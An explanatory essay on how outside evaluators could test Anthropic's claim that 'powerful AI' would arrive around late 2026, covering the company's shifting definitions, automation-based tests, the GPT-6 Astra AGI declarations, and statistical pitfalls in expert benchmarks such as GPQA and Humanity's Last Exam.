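# How to Test Whether a Company's "Powerful AI" Has Arrived

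## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expected "powerful AI" to appear around the end of 2026. It uses the term for AI that has the intellect of a top scientist in most fields, can use a computer in every way a person can, can work independently on jobs that last for days or weeks, and can control machines such as laboratory robots. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, knew of no other AI company with an official date for a comparable level of ability. Because Anthropic gave both a date and a description, people outside the company can try to check whether powerful AI has arrived.

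A *package* is the whole set of abilities that a company claims for one system. A *component* is one ability in the package that evaluators test on its own. Before testing either, evaluators need to know which version of the claim to hold the company to, and Anthropic has published more than one.

### What Anthropic told the White House

On 6 March Anthropic (2025) listed four properties of powerful AI in its response to a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy request for ideas on a national AI plan. The system would have an intellect "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" in most disciplines, including engineering, mathematics, biology and computer science. It could navigate every interface open to a human doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the web. It could reason through complex tasks on its own for "hours, days, or even weeks",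 seeking clarification and feedback when needed, like a highly capable employee. And it could control laboratory equipment, robotic systems and manufacturing tools "through digital connections".

Control of physical equipment is easy to overlook because the system does not need a body to do it. Evaluators could test this ability in a biology lab with a computer-controlled pipetting robot. They would give the system a protocol, the system would run the robot, and a technician would inspect the plates afterwards. A system that ruins the plates lacks an ability on Anthropic's list, even if it answers questions about biology well.

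In the same submission, Anthropic urged the government to build up its own capacity to test AI models for national security risks, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government could not use such tests to determine whether powerful AI, as Anthropic defined it, had arrived, because a model could cross every danger threshold in them and still be unable to finish a week of ordinary office work.

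### Where the bar moves

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an older and stricter version of the definition in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Amodei (2026) repeated that version in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and said that he was repeating it. The 2025 text sent to the government came between the two. The 2024 essay therefore rules out the suspicion that Anthropic made its definition stricter as its deadline approached, which comparing only the 2025 and 2026 versions might suggest.

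| Property | Amodei's essays, October 2024 and January 2026 | Anthropic's submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | "Smarter than" a Nobel winner across most relevant fields, including writing | "Matching or exceeding" Nobel winners across most disciplines; writing does not appear among the examples |
| Computer use | All the interfaces of a person working virtually, with more skill than the most capable humans | Ability to navigate all interfaces; no level of skill |
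| Long work | Completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification | Reasons through complex tasks over hours, days or weeks, seeking clarification and feedback |
| Physical equipment | Controls existing tools, robots and lab equipment; in theory could design its own | Controls lab equipment, robotic systems and manufacturing tools |
| Copies | Millions of instances, working separately or together | No requirement |
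| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | No requirement |

A system that exactly ties with Nobel winners would pass under the 2025 wording but fail under the 2024 wording. This difference matters less in practice, because a test of realistic size can seldom distinguish a tie from a slim win. The essays also give examples of what the intellect should produce, such as proofs of unsolved theorems, extremely good novels, and difficult codebases written from scratch. Producing these takes much more than answering exam questions correctly.

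The requirement for computer use changes more. Amodei's 2024 essay required more skill than the most capable people in the world have at everything one can do through a screen, from directing experiments to making videos. The submission requires only the ability to navigate the interfaces. A system as competent as an ordinary office worker could arguably meet that requirement while falling far short of the essay's.

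The number of copies and their speed depend partly on hardware. Amodei based the figure of millions of instances on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027, so a company could have a model with every listed ability but too little hardware to run a million copies of it. An evaluator would also have to choose a specific speed as the threshold, because the stated requirement spans a factor of ten. Elsewhere in the January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines systems hundreds of times faster than people and, in the same sentence, a country of them that takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

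In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic kept Amodei's summary phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but put it after the list of four properties and called it a useful conceptual framework. The natural reading is that one system with those properties would be enough. The submission is therefore the right text for checking what Anthropic told the government. But a system that met its definition would not show that something like 50 million such minds were working at once, which is what Amodei's essay on risk is about.

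### How firmly Anthropic held the date

In the copy of "Machines of Loving Grace" on the blog Brothers Judd, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take far longer, and he gave no latest date. Fast Company (2024) reported the forecast in similar terms.

In March 2025 Anthropic published three versions of the forecast, which differed in strength. The submission opens by predicting that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A page later, it says that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's website went further: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which had given 2026 only as the earliest case.

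If no system anywhere has the package by the summer of 2027, the website's forecast would be wrong. The dated sentence in the submission could still be true, because "could emerge as soon as" is compatible with any later date, and the prediction about the Administration would have another year and a half to come true. The website's forecast is the only one of the three that could be proved wrong that early, and it is fair to hold Anthropic to it because the company chose those words for the public.

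Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that something like this was still the company's view, according to Redwood Research. Four months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was more careful, writing that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" of the short timeline and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. Such hedges are easily lost when others repeat the claim. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune report, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, says that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners, a figure Amodei had introduced with the word "suppose".

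By June 2026 the forecast had become conditional. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if *scaling laws* held for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed regularity that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028, which is later than the website's window. This is not necessarily a retreat, because "likely" under a condition is still stronger than the "could" of 2024, and Amodei did not present the new range as a correction.

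In the autumn, Amodei wrote as if the important threshold still lay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and argued for slowing down to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He did not equate those critical levels with powerful AI. His proposal makes the forecast harder to score later, because a company that slows down on purpose may miss its date even if it judged the technology correctly.

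Anthropic's statements around its later sale of shares to the public also suggest that "powerful AI" had not arrived. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people, as something AI cannot yet do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from earlier in the year, says of this ability, "We are not there yet". This is weak evidence about whether AI has the full set of properties being tested, because building a successor is not one of them. Still, a system with Nobel-level ability in computer science that could work independently for weeks would probably get most of the way there. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that, at the stock-market listing on 19 November, Amodei spoke of what "sufficiently powerful AI" *could* do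 for medicine.

Amodei came closest to announcing an arrival that month, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Different systems could do that in different domains without any one of them having all the properties of "powerful AI". People inside the company believe that superintelligent AI will arrive soon, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. That belief is about a future arrival, and "superintelligent" has a different meaning from "powerful".

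By early December 2026, when the website's window had just opened, Anthropic appears to have said neither that powerful AI had arrived nor that it was late. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from 3 December, mentions many chief executives who suggest that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) is already here, and suggests that such talk may be premature. The article also says Amodei suggested in 2024 that AGI was nowhere near, which is hard to reconcile with "as early as 2026".

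### The vocabulary of a test

A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, to test whether an AI can close a company's books at the end of the month, evaluators might collect 40 sets of accounts with planted errors and count a set as solved if the AI finds every error and the final balance is right.

A *model* is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces text or other output. It cannot open a spreadsheet on its own. The evaluators test a *system*, which is a fixed version of the model together with its harness, tools and computing budget. If one team gives a model a spreadsheet program and an hour of computing for each set of accounts, and another team gives the same model neither, they are testing two systems and should expect different scores.

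The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it step by step. In the bookkeeping test, it sends the model a picture of the screen, passes the model's clicks to the computer, saves notes and starts the next step. A harness that loses the notes after fifty steps could make the system fail on long accounts even though the model can do each step. An *agent* is a system that works toward a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. In the same test, an agent opens the ledger, finds a payment with no invoice, searches the email archive for the invoice and corrects the entry. A chatbot that answers a single question about accounting rules is not working as an agent.

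An AI's score means little without a *human baseline*, which is the measured score of a specified kind of person on the same tasks under stated conditions. For example, twenty accountants with five years of experience, given the same files as the AI and four hours for each set, might solve 70% of the tasks. Students given one hour would produce a different baseline. Anthropic's phrase "Nobel Prize winners" specifies a kind of person but no tasks, conditions or measured result, so it is not a human baseline.

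The evaluators also need accounts that the model has not been trained on. If the 40 sets and their solutions are on the web, the developer may have unintentionally trained the model on them. A *private test set* consists of tasks and answers that neither the developer nor the public has seen. Here, the evaluators would write 40 new sets of accounts and keep the solutions on their own machines.

Now let the system solve 30 of the 40. Its *success rate* is 75%, five points above the accountants. But 40 tasks are a small sample of all the accounts in the world, and another 40 might have gone differently. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, the usual approximation to a 95% interval is

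$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $n = 40$, the interval runs from about 62% to 88%. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The accountants' 70% is well inside the 62% to 88% interval, so the test has not shown that the system is better than the accountants. With 300 solved out of 400, the interval shrinks to roughly 71% to 79%. Its lower end is just above 70%, but this would show that the system is better only if the human figure were exact, which it isn't. The formula is also unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 40 successes out of 40, it gives an interval of zero width, although a system with a true rate of 93% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

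### Why one high score cannot settle it

Amodei has cited one measurement as a sign of progress toward powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay, he notes that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, a link-blog post by skybrian, reproduces the passage. The finding is relevant to the long-work component of the claim, which extends to tasks lasting weeks, but not to the components involving video or a pipetting robot.

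Even a much stronger result would leave the same gaps. A columnist wrote in Veja's *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer “dominar o mundo*” that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. Mathematicians need to confirm that claim before anyone relies on it. If it were true, Claude would have done one of the things Amodei's definition names, but in only one discipline, and the definition requires "most". Evaluators would still have to test whether Claude could do other tasks, such as booking a flight on an unfamiliar website.

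A serious objection to testing each field separately is that abilities in AI models tend to rise together. Amodei argues that with more computing power and training, systems get predictably better "at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". If so, a very high score in one field is evidence about the others, and separate tests might be a waste of effort. Evaluators can use this pattern to forecast what they will probably find, but the forecast assumes that the pattern holds for this system and for skills that nobody has yet measured well, which is part of what they want to learn.

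The package is present only if every component is, so it cannot be more probable than its least probable component. Evaluators who are 95% sure that a system has expert knowledge but only 30% sure that it can run laboratory equipment can be at most 30% sure that it has the whole package. If they are 90% sure of each of the four components, their confidence in the package can be at most 90%, and it could be as low as 60% if each component would fail in different circumstances.

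The components also have to belong to the same system. A company might set a record in mathematics with a model that runs for a week on each problem, and a record in computer use with a smaller, faster model in a different harness. Both records could be genuine even if no single system could achieve both.

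## Turning the claim into statements that can fail

A statement can fail if someone can describe, before any testing, a result that would make it false. One example is "The system solves at least 30 of these 40 sets of accounts." "The system has the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner" cannot fail yet, because two people could watch the same system do the same work and disagree about whether it shows that intellect. Most of Anthropic's phrases have a lenient reading and a strict one, and evaluators need to choose between them before they see any scores.

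### Two readings of each phrase

On a lenient reading, a system matches "Nobel Prize winners" if it answers difficult questions in their fields as well as they do. On a strict reading, it must also do the kind of work that wins the prize, which means finding a question worth asking and then answering it. A system would meet only the lenient reading if it beat ten chemistry laureates on a written exam of new questions but, given a year of unpublished data from a laboratory, proposed nothing that specialist reviewers wanted to pursue. The evaluators would also need substitutes for some of the laureates, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, computer science or engineering, three of the four disciplines that Anthropic names. They should compare the system with each laureate only in that laureate's own field, since beating a physics laureate at biology would prove little if the laureate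 knows less biology than a second-year student, as may well be the case.

Whether a system has mastered "most disciplines" depends on which disciplines are counted. Suppose a university has 30 departments, 15 of them in science and engineering, and a system reaches the required level in 12 of those 15 but in no others. It has mastered 80% of the science and engineering departments but only 40% of all departments. A lenient evaluator would let the company choose the list of disciplines, while a strict one would use a list that someone else fixed in advance.

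On a lenient reading of "all interfaces", a system qualifies if it can use every channel that Anthropic mentions, such as video and the mouse. On a strict reading, it must be able to use any program that an office worker can, so one failure is enough to disprove the claim. A system might pass a test in each channel and still be unable to follow a video call with three people talking over each other while one shares a spreadsheet. But the strict reading is a poor test if taken literally, because there will always be some strange old program that new users can't work out, even if they are human. Evaluators could instead draw programs at random from a fixed catalogue and say in advance how many failures they will accept.

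The phrase "hours, days, or even weeks" is ambiguous in two ways. Because of the word "or", a lenient evaluator could accept a system that manages three-hour jobs but fails at two-week ones, while a strict evaluator would reject it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt points out the second ambiguity in Amodei's similar wording. The time could be how long the task would take an experienced person, or how long the AI works without human involvement. A system that does a week of human work in forty minutes qualifies only in the first sense, while one that takes a week to do an hour of human work qualifies only in the second. Which sense is stricter depends on the system's speed. At ten times human speed, a week of productive running would contain ten weeks of human work.

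Finally, the system is supposed to seek clarification "much like a highly capable employee". A lenient evaluator would let it ask anything, as long as it finishes the job. A strict one would expect it to ask what such an employee would ask, and nothing else. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its GPT-6 Astra model can fill routine gaps from context and ask questions when a missing detail could materially affect the outcome. To test for this, evaluators could tell a system to organize a conference and leave twelve details out of the instructions. Ten would be trivial, such as the font on the name badges. A good employee would ask about the other two: which of two budgets applies, and whether the venue needs step-free access. A system that organizes the conference well after asking about all twelve, or after asking about none and guessing right, would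 pass the lenient test and fail the strict one.

Five phrases with two readings each give 32 versions of the claim, but evaluators do not have to choose one. A system that fails the lenient reading of any phrase fails every version, and a system that passes all the strict readings passes every version. For any other system, the verdict depends on the readings chosen, so evaluators should report the result under each reading. The two senses of working time need separate tests, because a system can pass either one and fail the other.

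### Automation as the test

Greenblatt avoided most of these choices in his November 2025 post. He started from the list in Amodei's 2024 essay, which sets a higher bar than the submission to the government, and worked out what such a system could automate. He inferred three kinds of automation:

1. *AI research and development.* The system could advance AI without human help, at least about as fast as people do now. It could still ask people an occasional question about priorities.
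2. *Scientific research that people can do remotely.* In most of the relevant fields, the system could take over virtually all of this work at any one company or laboratory, once it had enough background.
3. *Office work that people can do remotely.* The system could do the vast majority of these jobs.

Powerful AI would not have to take over every laboratory and office at once, because there might not be enough computing power. Greenblatt guessed that there would be enough for more than a quarter of remote white-collar work in the United States.

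Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, and charitably extended it to the first half. If AI systems obviously cannot do any of the three by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as clearly false. This rule is generous to Anthropic, because a system that automated AI research but could not do a bookkeeper's job would keep the prediction from being clearly false without making it true. He expected automated AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The others could take longer to judge, partly because a system needs time to learn what a particular job involves. Outsiders might have to wait even longer if a company kept its best system to itself.

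Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and supposed that Anthropic meant about 50%. The main reason for his estimate was a trend in METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If the trend continued, AI systems at the end of 2026 would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time and 3-hour tasks about 80% of the time. But he estimated that for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would already have to be doing virtually all the research engineering at an AI company by December 2026.

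He also thought that METR's figures overstated what AI could do inside a company, so he halved them. METR compares AI with good engineers, but a system that fully automates engineering has to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks. He thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away once engineering was fully automated. AI that made engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%.

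These reasons depend heavily on AI continuing to improve at its earlier pace. If progress has sped up as much as Amodei reported in September 2026, 6% is probably too low. Greenblatt had said in advance that he would raise his estimate to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing multi-week tasks inside AI companies.

Greenblatt replaced Anthropic's list of abilities with effects that those abilities might have on work. A system could have every ability on the list and still replace few workers, because it costs more than they do or the law requires a human signature. Greenblatt largely avoids this problem by considering what AI could automate if people chose to use it and regulators allowed it.

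Greenblatt's assumption that the system could take over a whole company's research is harder to defend. In a footnote, he acknowledges that Amodei may have meant an intellect like one laureate's, without the variety of thinking in a large organization. Such a system might be able to do any single job in a laboratory but not run the laboratory. He sets this possibility aside because it fits badly with the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But Anthropic offers that phrase in the submission only as a useful framework.

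A system could also pass Greenblatt's tests without having every ability on the list, since AI research does not require Nobel-level biology. All three tests cover remote work, and Greenblatt left the control of physical equipment out of the list he quoted, so a system might pass them and still mishandle the plates in the biology lab. His tests are therefore more useful as a check on the list of abilities than as a replacement for it. If a system passes a separate test of each ability but cannot do a remote bookkeeper's job, at least one of those tests was probably too easy.

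### Judging the definition before the system

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, offers a procedure for comparing definitions of AGI before anyone applies them to a system. It has six criteria. The first five each receive a score of low, partial or high:

- *C1, operationalizability:* whether evaluators can turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome.
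- *C2, generality:* whether a system must succeed across a range of fields fixed in advance, or on kinds of task for which nobody prepared it.
- *C3, autonomy:* whether the definition states clearly if the system must work on its own. A definition that clearly says prompted answers are enough also scores high.
- *C4, reference standard:* whether the definition states precisely what the system has to match, such as a median adult or a specialist.
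- *C5, stability:* whether the same rule keeps the same meaning over time, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the results.

C6 is an unscored record of who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. A company's financial interest matters if governments or investors intend to rely on its definition, though it does not make the definition false.

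| What counts as AGI | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or beating humans at most mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reaching a set level of skill and breadth (Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
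| Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new kinds of task efficiently (the ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that nobody should set a single threshold at all, scores low on C1 and receives no other scores.

The definition in the first row makes AGI easiest to announce and has the worst scores. That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because no single person or company had proposed the definition. Aguilera Briones assembled it from common ways of talking about AGI. The other four rows are based on published definitions.

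Aguilera Briones then applied the procedure to a typical claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim could be true under the first definition. It was false under the fourth, because the systems that researchers had tested by 2025 had serious gaps in areas such as long-term memory. People who make the claim compare AI with a well-educated adult, as the fourth definition does, but choose the tasks themselves, as the first allows. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they do not carry over to newer systems.

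One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and Aguilera Briones admits that this makes the work a plausible proposal and not a validated instrument. Nobody has shown that independent raters would assign the same scores, or that a government or standards body would adopt the procedure. Nobody has applied it to cases chosen by someone else, either.

The criteria are still useful for finding gaps in Anthropic's wording. Anthropic describes abilities that a system could lack but gives no test for them (C1: partial). It requires breadth but leaves the list of disciplines open (C2: partial). It says the system works autonomously and asks for clarification, but not how much help is too much (C3: partial). It names Nobel winners but no tasks or conditions (C4: partial). The required skill with computers changed between Amodei's 2024 essay and the 2025 submission,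 with no record of why (C5: partial). OpenAI's Charter received the same five scores. As for C6, Anthropic wrote the definition, benefits commercially if people believe powerful AI is near, and named nobody outside the company to decide whether it has arrived. Evaluators can improve the first four scores by publishing a list of disciplines, a set of tasks, a human baseline and a limit on help before they begin.

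### September 2026: a claim without a test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said he personally thought so, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

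Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and two sentences after his claim Huang announced that 400,000 more were coming online. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces both posts.

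No test of Astra could prove Brockman's statement wrong, because even if Astra failed every task evaluators gave it, the next model might still succeed. Huang's statement is firmer, but he did not define AGI. He had already declared its arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

OpenAI once had a stronger reason to be precise about AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because some of Microsoft's rights lasted until AGI arrived. In April 2026, they changed the contract so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones, as Aguilera Briones recounts. At the Astra briefing, Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called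 AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. A declaration that moves money between companies needs a test that both sides accept, but Brockman's declaration moved no money, so he could make it without such a test.

He could still have used OpenAI's own Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. This result fits poorly with the claim that Astra opened a new era, but it doesn't settle whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, because the ranking compares AI models with each other and not with human workers.

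The critics made different arguments. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, replied that concluding AGI has arrived requires a clear definition and convincing evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI without a usable definition.

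Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales went further and said he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Evaluators could test this claim by giving a few hundred such tasks to children and to Astra and checking whether there are any that only the children can do. Finding one would show that Astra does not match every human mental ability, which is the standard Walsh had in mind. It would not show that Astra falls short of the standard in OpenAI's Charter, because few employers pay for such tasks.

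A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, to the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a pass mark for theirs, saying that success at eight or more of its ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

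The Society found evidence about Astra in several areas, including computer use, software engineering and science, but not in others. For the imitation game, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also stressed that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so even a complete set of results could have been disputed.

### One system for every ability

Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The result is relevant to the claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, but OpenAI said that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra formalized the proof, writing it so that a computer could check each step, and verified it. Independent mathematicians had not yet confirmed the proof at the time of the AGI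 Society's comparison.

Even if the proof is correct, it does not show that Astra can produce such proofs. And Astra's skill at filling in forms does not show that the internal model can fill in forms. To see why this matters for a package, write $H(s,c)$ for "system $s$ has component $c$". Two statements are then easy to confuse:

$$\forall c\;\exists s:\ H(s,c) \qquad\qquad \exists s\;\forall c:\ H(s,c)$$

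The left-hand statement means that each component is present in at least one system, while the right-hand statement means that a single system has every component. The right-hand statement implies the left-hand one, but not the reverse. Separate models for theorems, computer use and laboratory robots would satisfy only the left-hand statement. Anthropic described the properties of one kind of system, so evaluators should test the right-hand statement.

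The internal model might have every ability that Astra has, and more. OpenAI would then already have a system that satisfies more of the claim than Astra does, but outsiders could not know this until someone tested that model on the other components. Until then, the correct entry for each of those components is "unknown", not "failed".

Evaluators should therefore choose one version of the model and one harness before the first test and use them for all the tests. The harness has to stay the same because Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in one harness and 99.9% in another. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the evaluators have to repeat the earlier tests or keep using the old version. Evidence from earlier GPT models, such as the evidence the AGI Society had for the imitation game, can suggest what Astra will probably do but cannot count as Astra's result.

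A company could try to meet the condition by combining its models. OpenAI, for example, could put both behind one chat window, with software that sends mathematics to the internal model and everything else to Astra. Evaluators could fairly count this as one system, with the internal model as one of Astra's tools, provided OpenAI fixed the arrangement in advance and the software chose the model for each task. If an employee chose the model, a person would be doing part of the work. The evaluators would still have to test the combination itself instead of adding up the scores of its parts, because the software might send a biology problem that involves difficult mathematics to the wrong model.

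## Expert questions across disciplines

Once evaluators have fixed one version of one system, they can test the first component of Anthropic's package, an intellect that matches Nobel winners in most disciplines. Most existing tests of expert knowledge are exams made of *closed questions*, which each have one correct answer that the question writer settled in advance. A grader only has to compare the system's answer with the key.

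### How experts build an exam

GPQA is a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote questions in their own fields, and other specialists in the same field answered them to test whether a second expert could reach the same answer. Skilled people from other fields then tried the questions with web access, to test whether a search engine was enough. The best-known version, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. According to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the experts answered these correctly and most of the non-experts got them wrong.

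Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for non-experts. Each question has four options, so the non-experts scored only nine percentage points above chance, even with web access. GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking with 96.3%.

The size of Astra's lead over people depends on the human baseline. LabIndex reports that experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards, and 81.3% on the Diamond questions. Inside Job gives 69.7%. The 81.3% probably overstates the experts' ability, because their answers helped decide which questions stayed in the set. Astra is well above all four figures, and the sampling error on 198 questions is less than three points at its score. It has overtaken the typical specialist with a PhD on multiple-choice questions in three sciences.

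Evaluators should still run the exam themselves. When Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models independently, ran GPQA Diamond 16 times on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model averaged 55%, compared with a claimed score of 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings, such as prompt wording.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers far more ground. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors tested their questions on leading AI models about 70,000 times. The models failed to answer around 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers, who chose the final 2,500. Nearly 1,000 experts took part, according to the University of Sydney (2026), whose example questions include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports. A human baseline for HLE would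 need dozens of specialists, each answering only in their own field, because hardly anyone could answer both of those questions.

FrontierMath tests mathematics in depth. Mathematicians wrote original problems for it, most of which are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The AI system being tested can run Python code as it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and that Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

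QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated exam can no longer distinguish a strong system from a stronger one. Epoch's estimates of effort, given in hours and days, don't show what a good mathematician would score under the same conditions.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

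HLE's builders removed questions that current models could answer, because an exam on which every model scores 95% is useless for tracking progress. Low scores on HLE therefore partly reflect this selection, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose biologists write 1,000 questions that represent their field fairly, and model A answers 900 of them correctly. The exam's builders delete those 900, so model A scores 0% on the remaining 100, although it answered 90% of the original set. Model B also answers 900 of the original 1,000 correctly but misses mostly different questions, so it might get 80 of the remaining 100. The exam would then show an 80-point gap between two models with the same overall knowledge of biology.

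Model A's score might even rise without any improvement in the model. An AI model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 100 questions will be ones that model A usually gets right but happened to miss during the filtering. It would answer some of those correctly on a second try.

The filter also selects for trick questions. The forum commenter Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, cites a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. If a chemist answers "radon", that is weak evidence of ignorance of chemistry.

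A score on a filtered exam is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a discipline the system knows. To test Anthropic's claim, evaluators need to include questions that today's models find easy, in the same proportion as in the discipline. GPQA also filtered its questions, but by whether people with a search engine could answer them, so its selection favors no particular model.

### Wrong answers in the key

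Removing the questions that models solve also raises the exam's error rate. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 biology questions, or 3%, have a wrong official answer. A model that knows 90% of the material solves 873 of the 970 sound questions, and the builders delete those. Correct answers to the 30 faulty questions don't match the official ones, so nearly all 30 stay in the exam. That leaves about 127 questions, and about 24% of them have wrong official answers.

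HLE's reviewers were unlikely to catch such errors because they did not have to check an answer in full if that would take more than about five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later audited the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research. For the 321 text-only questions, Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation.

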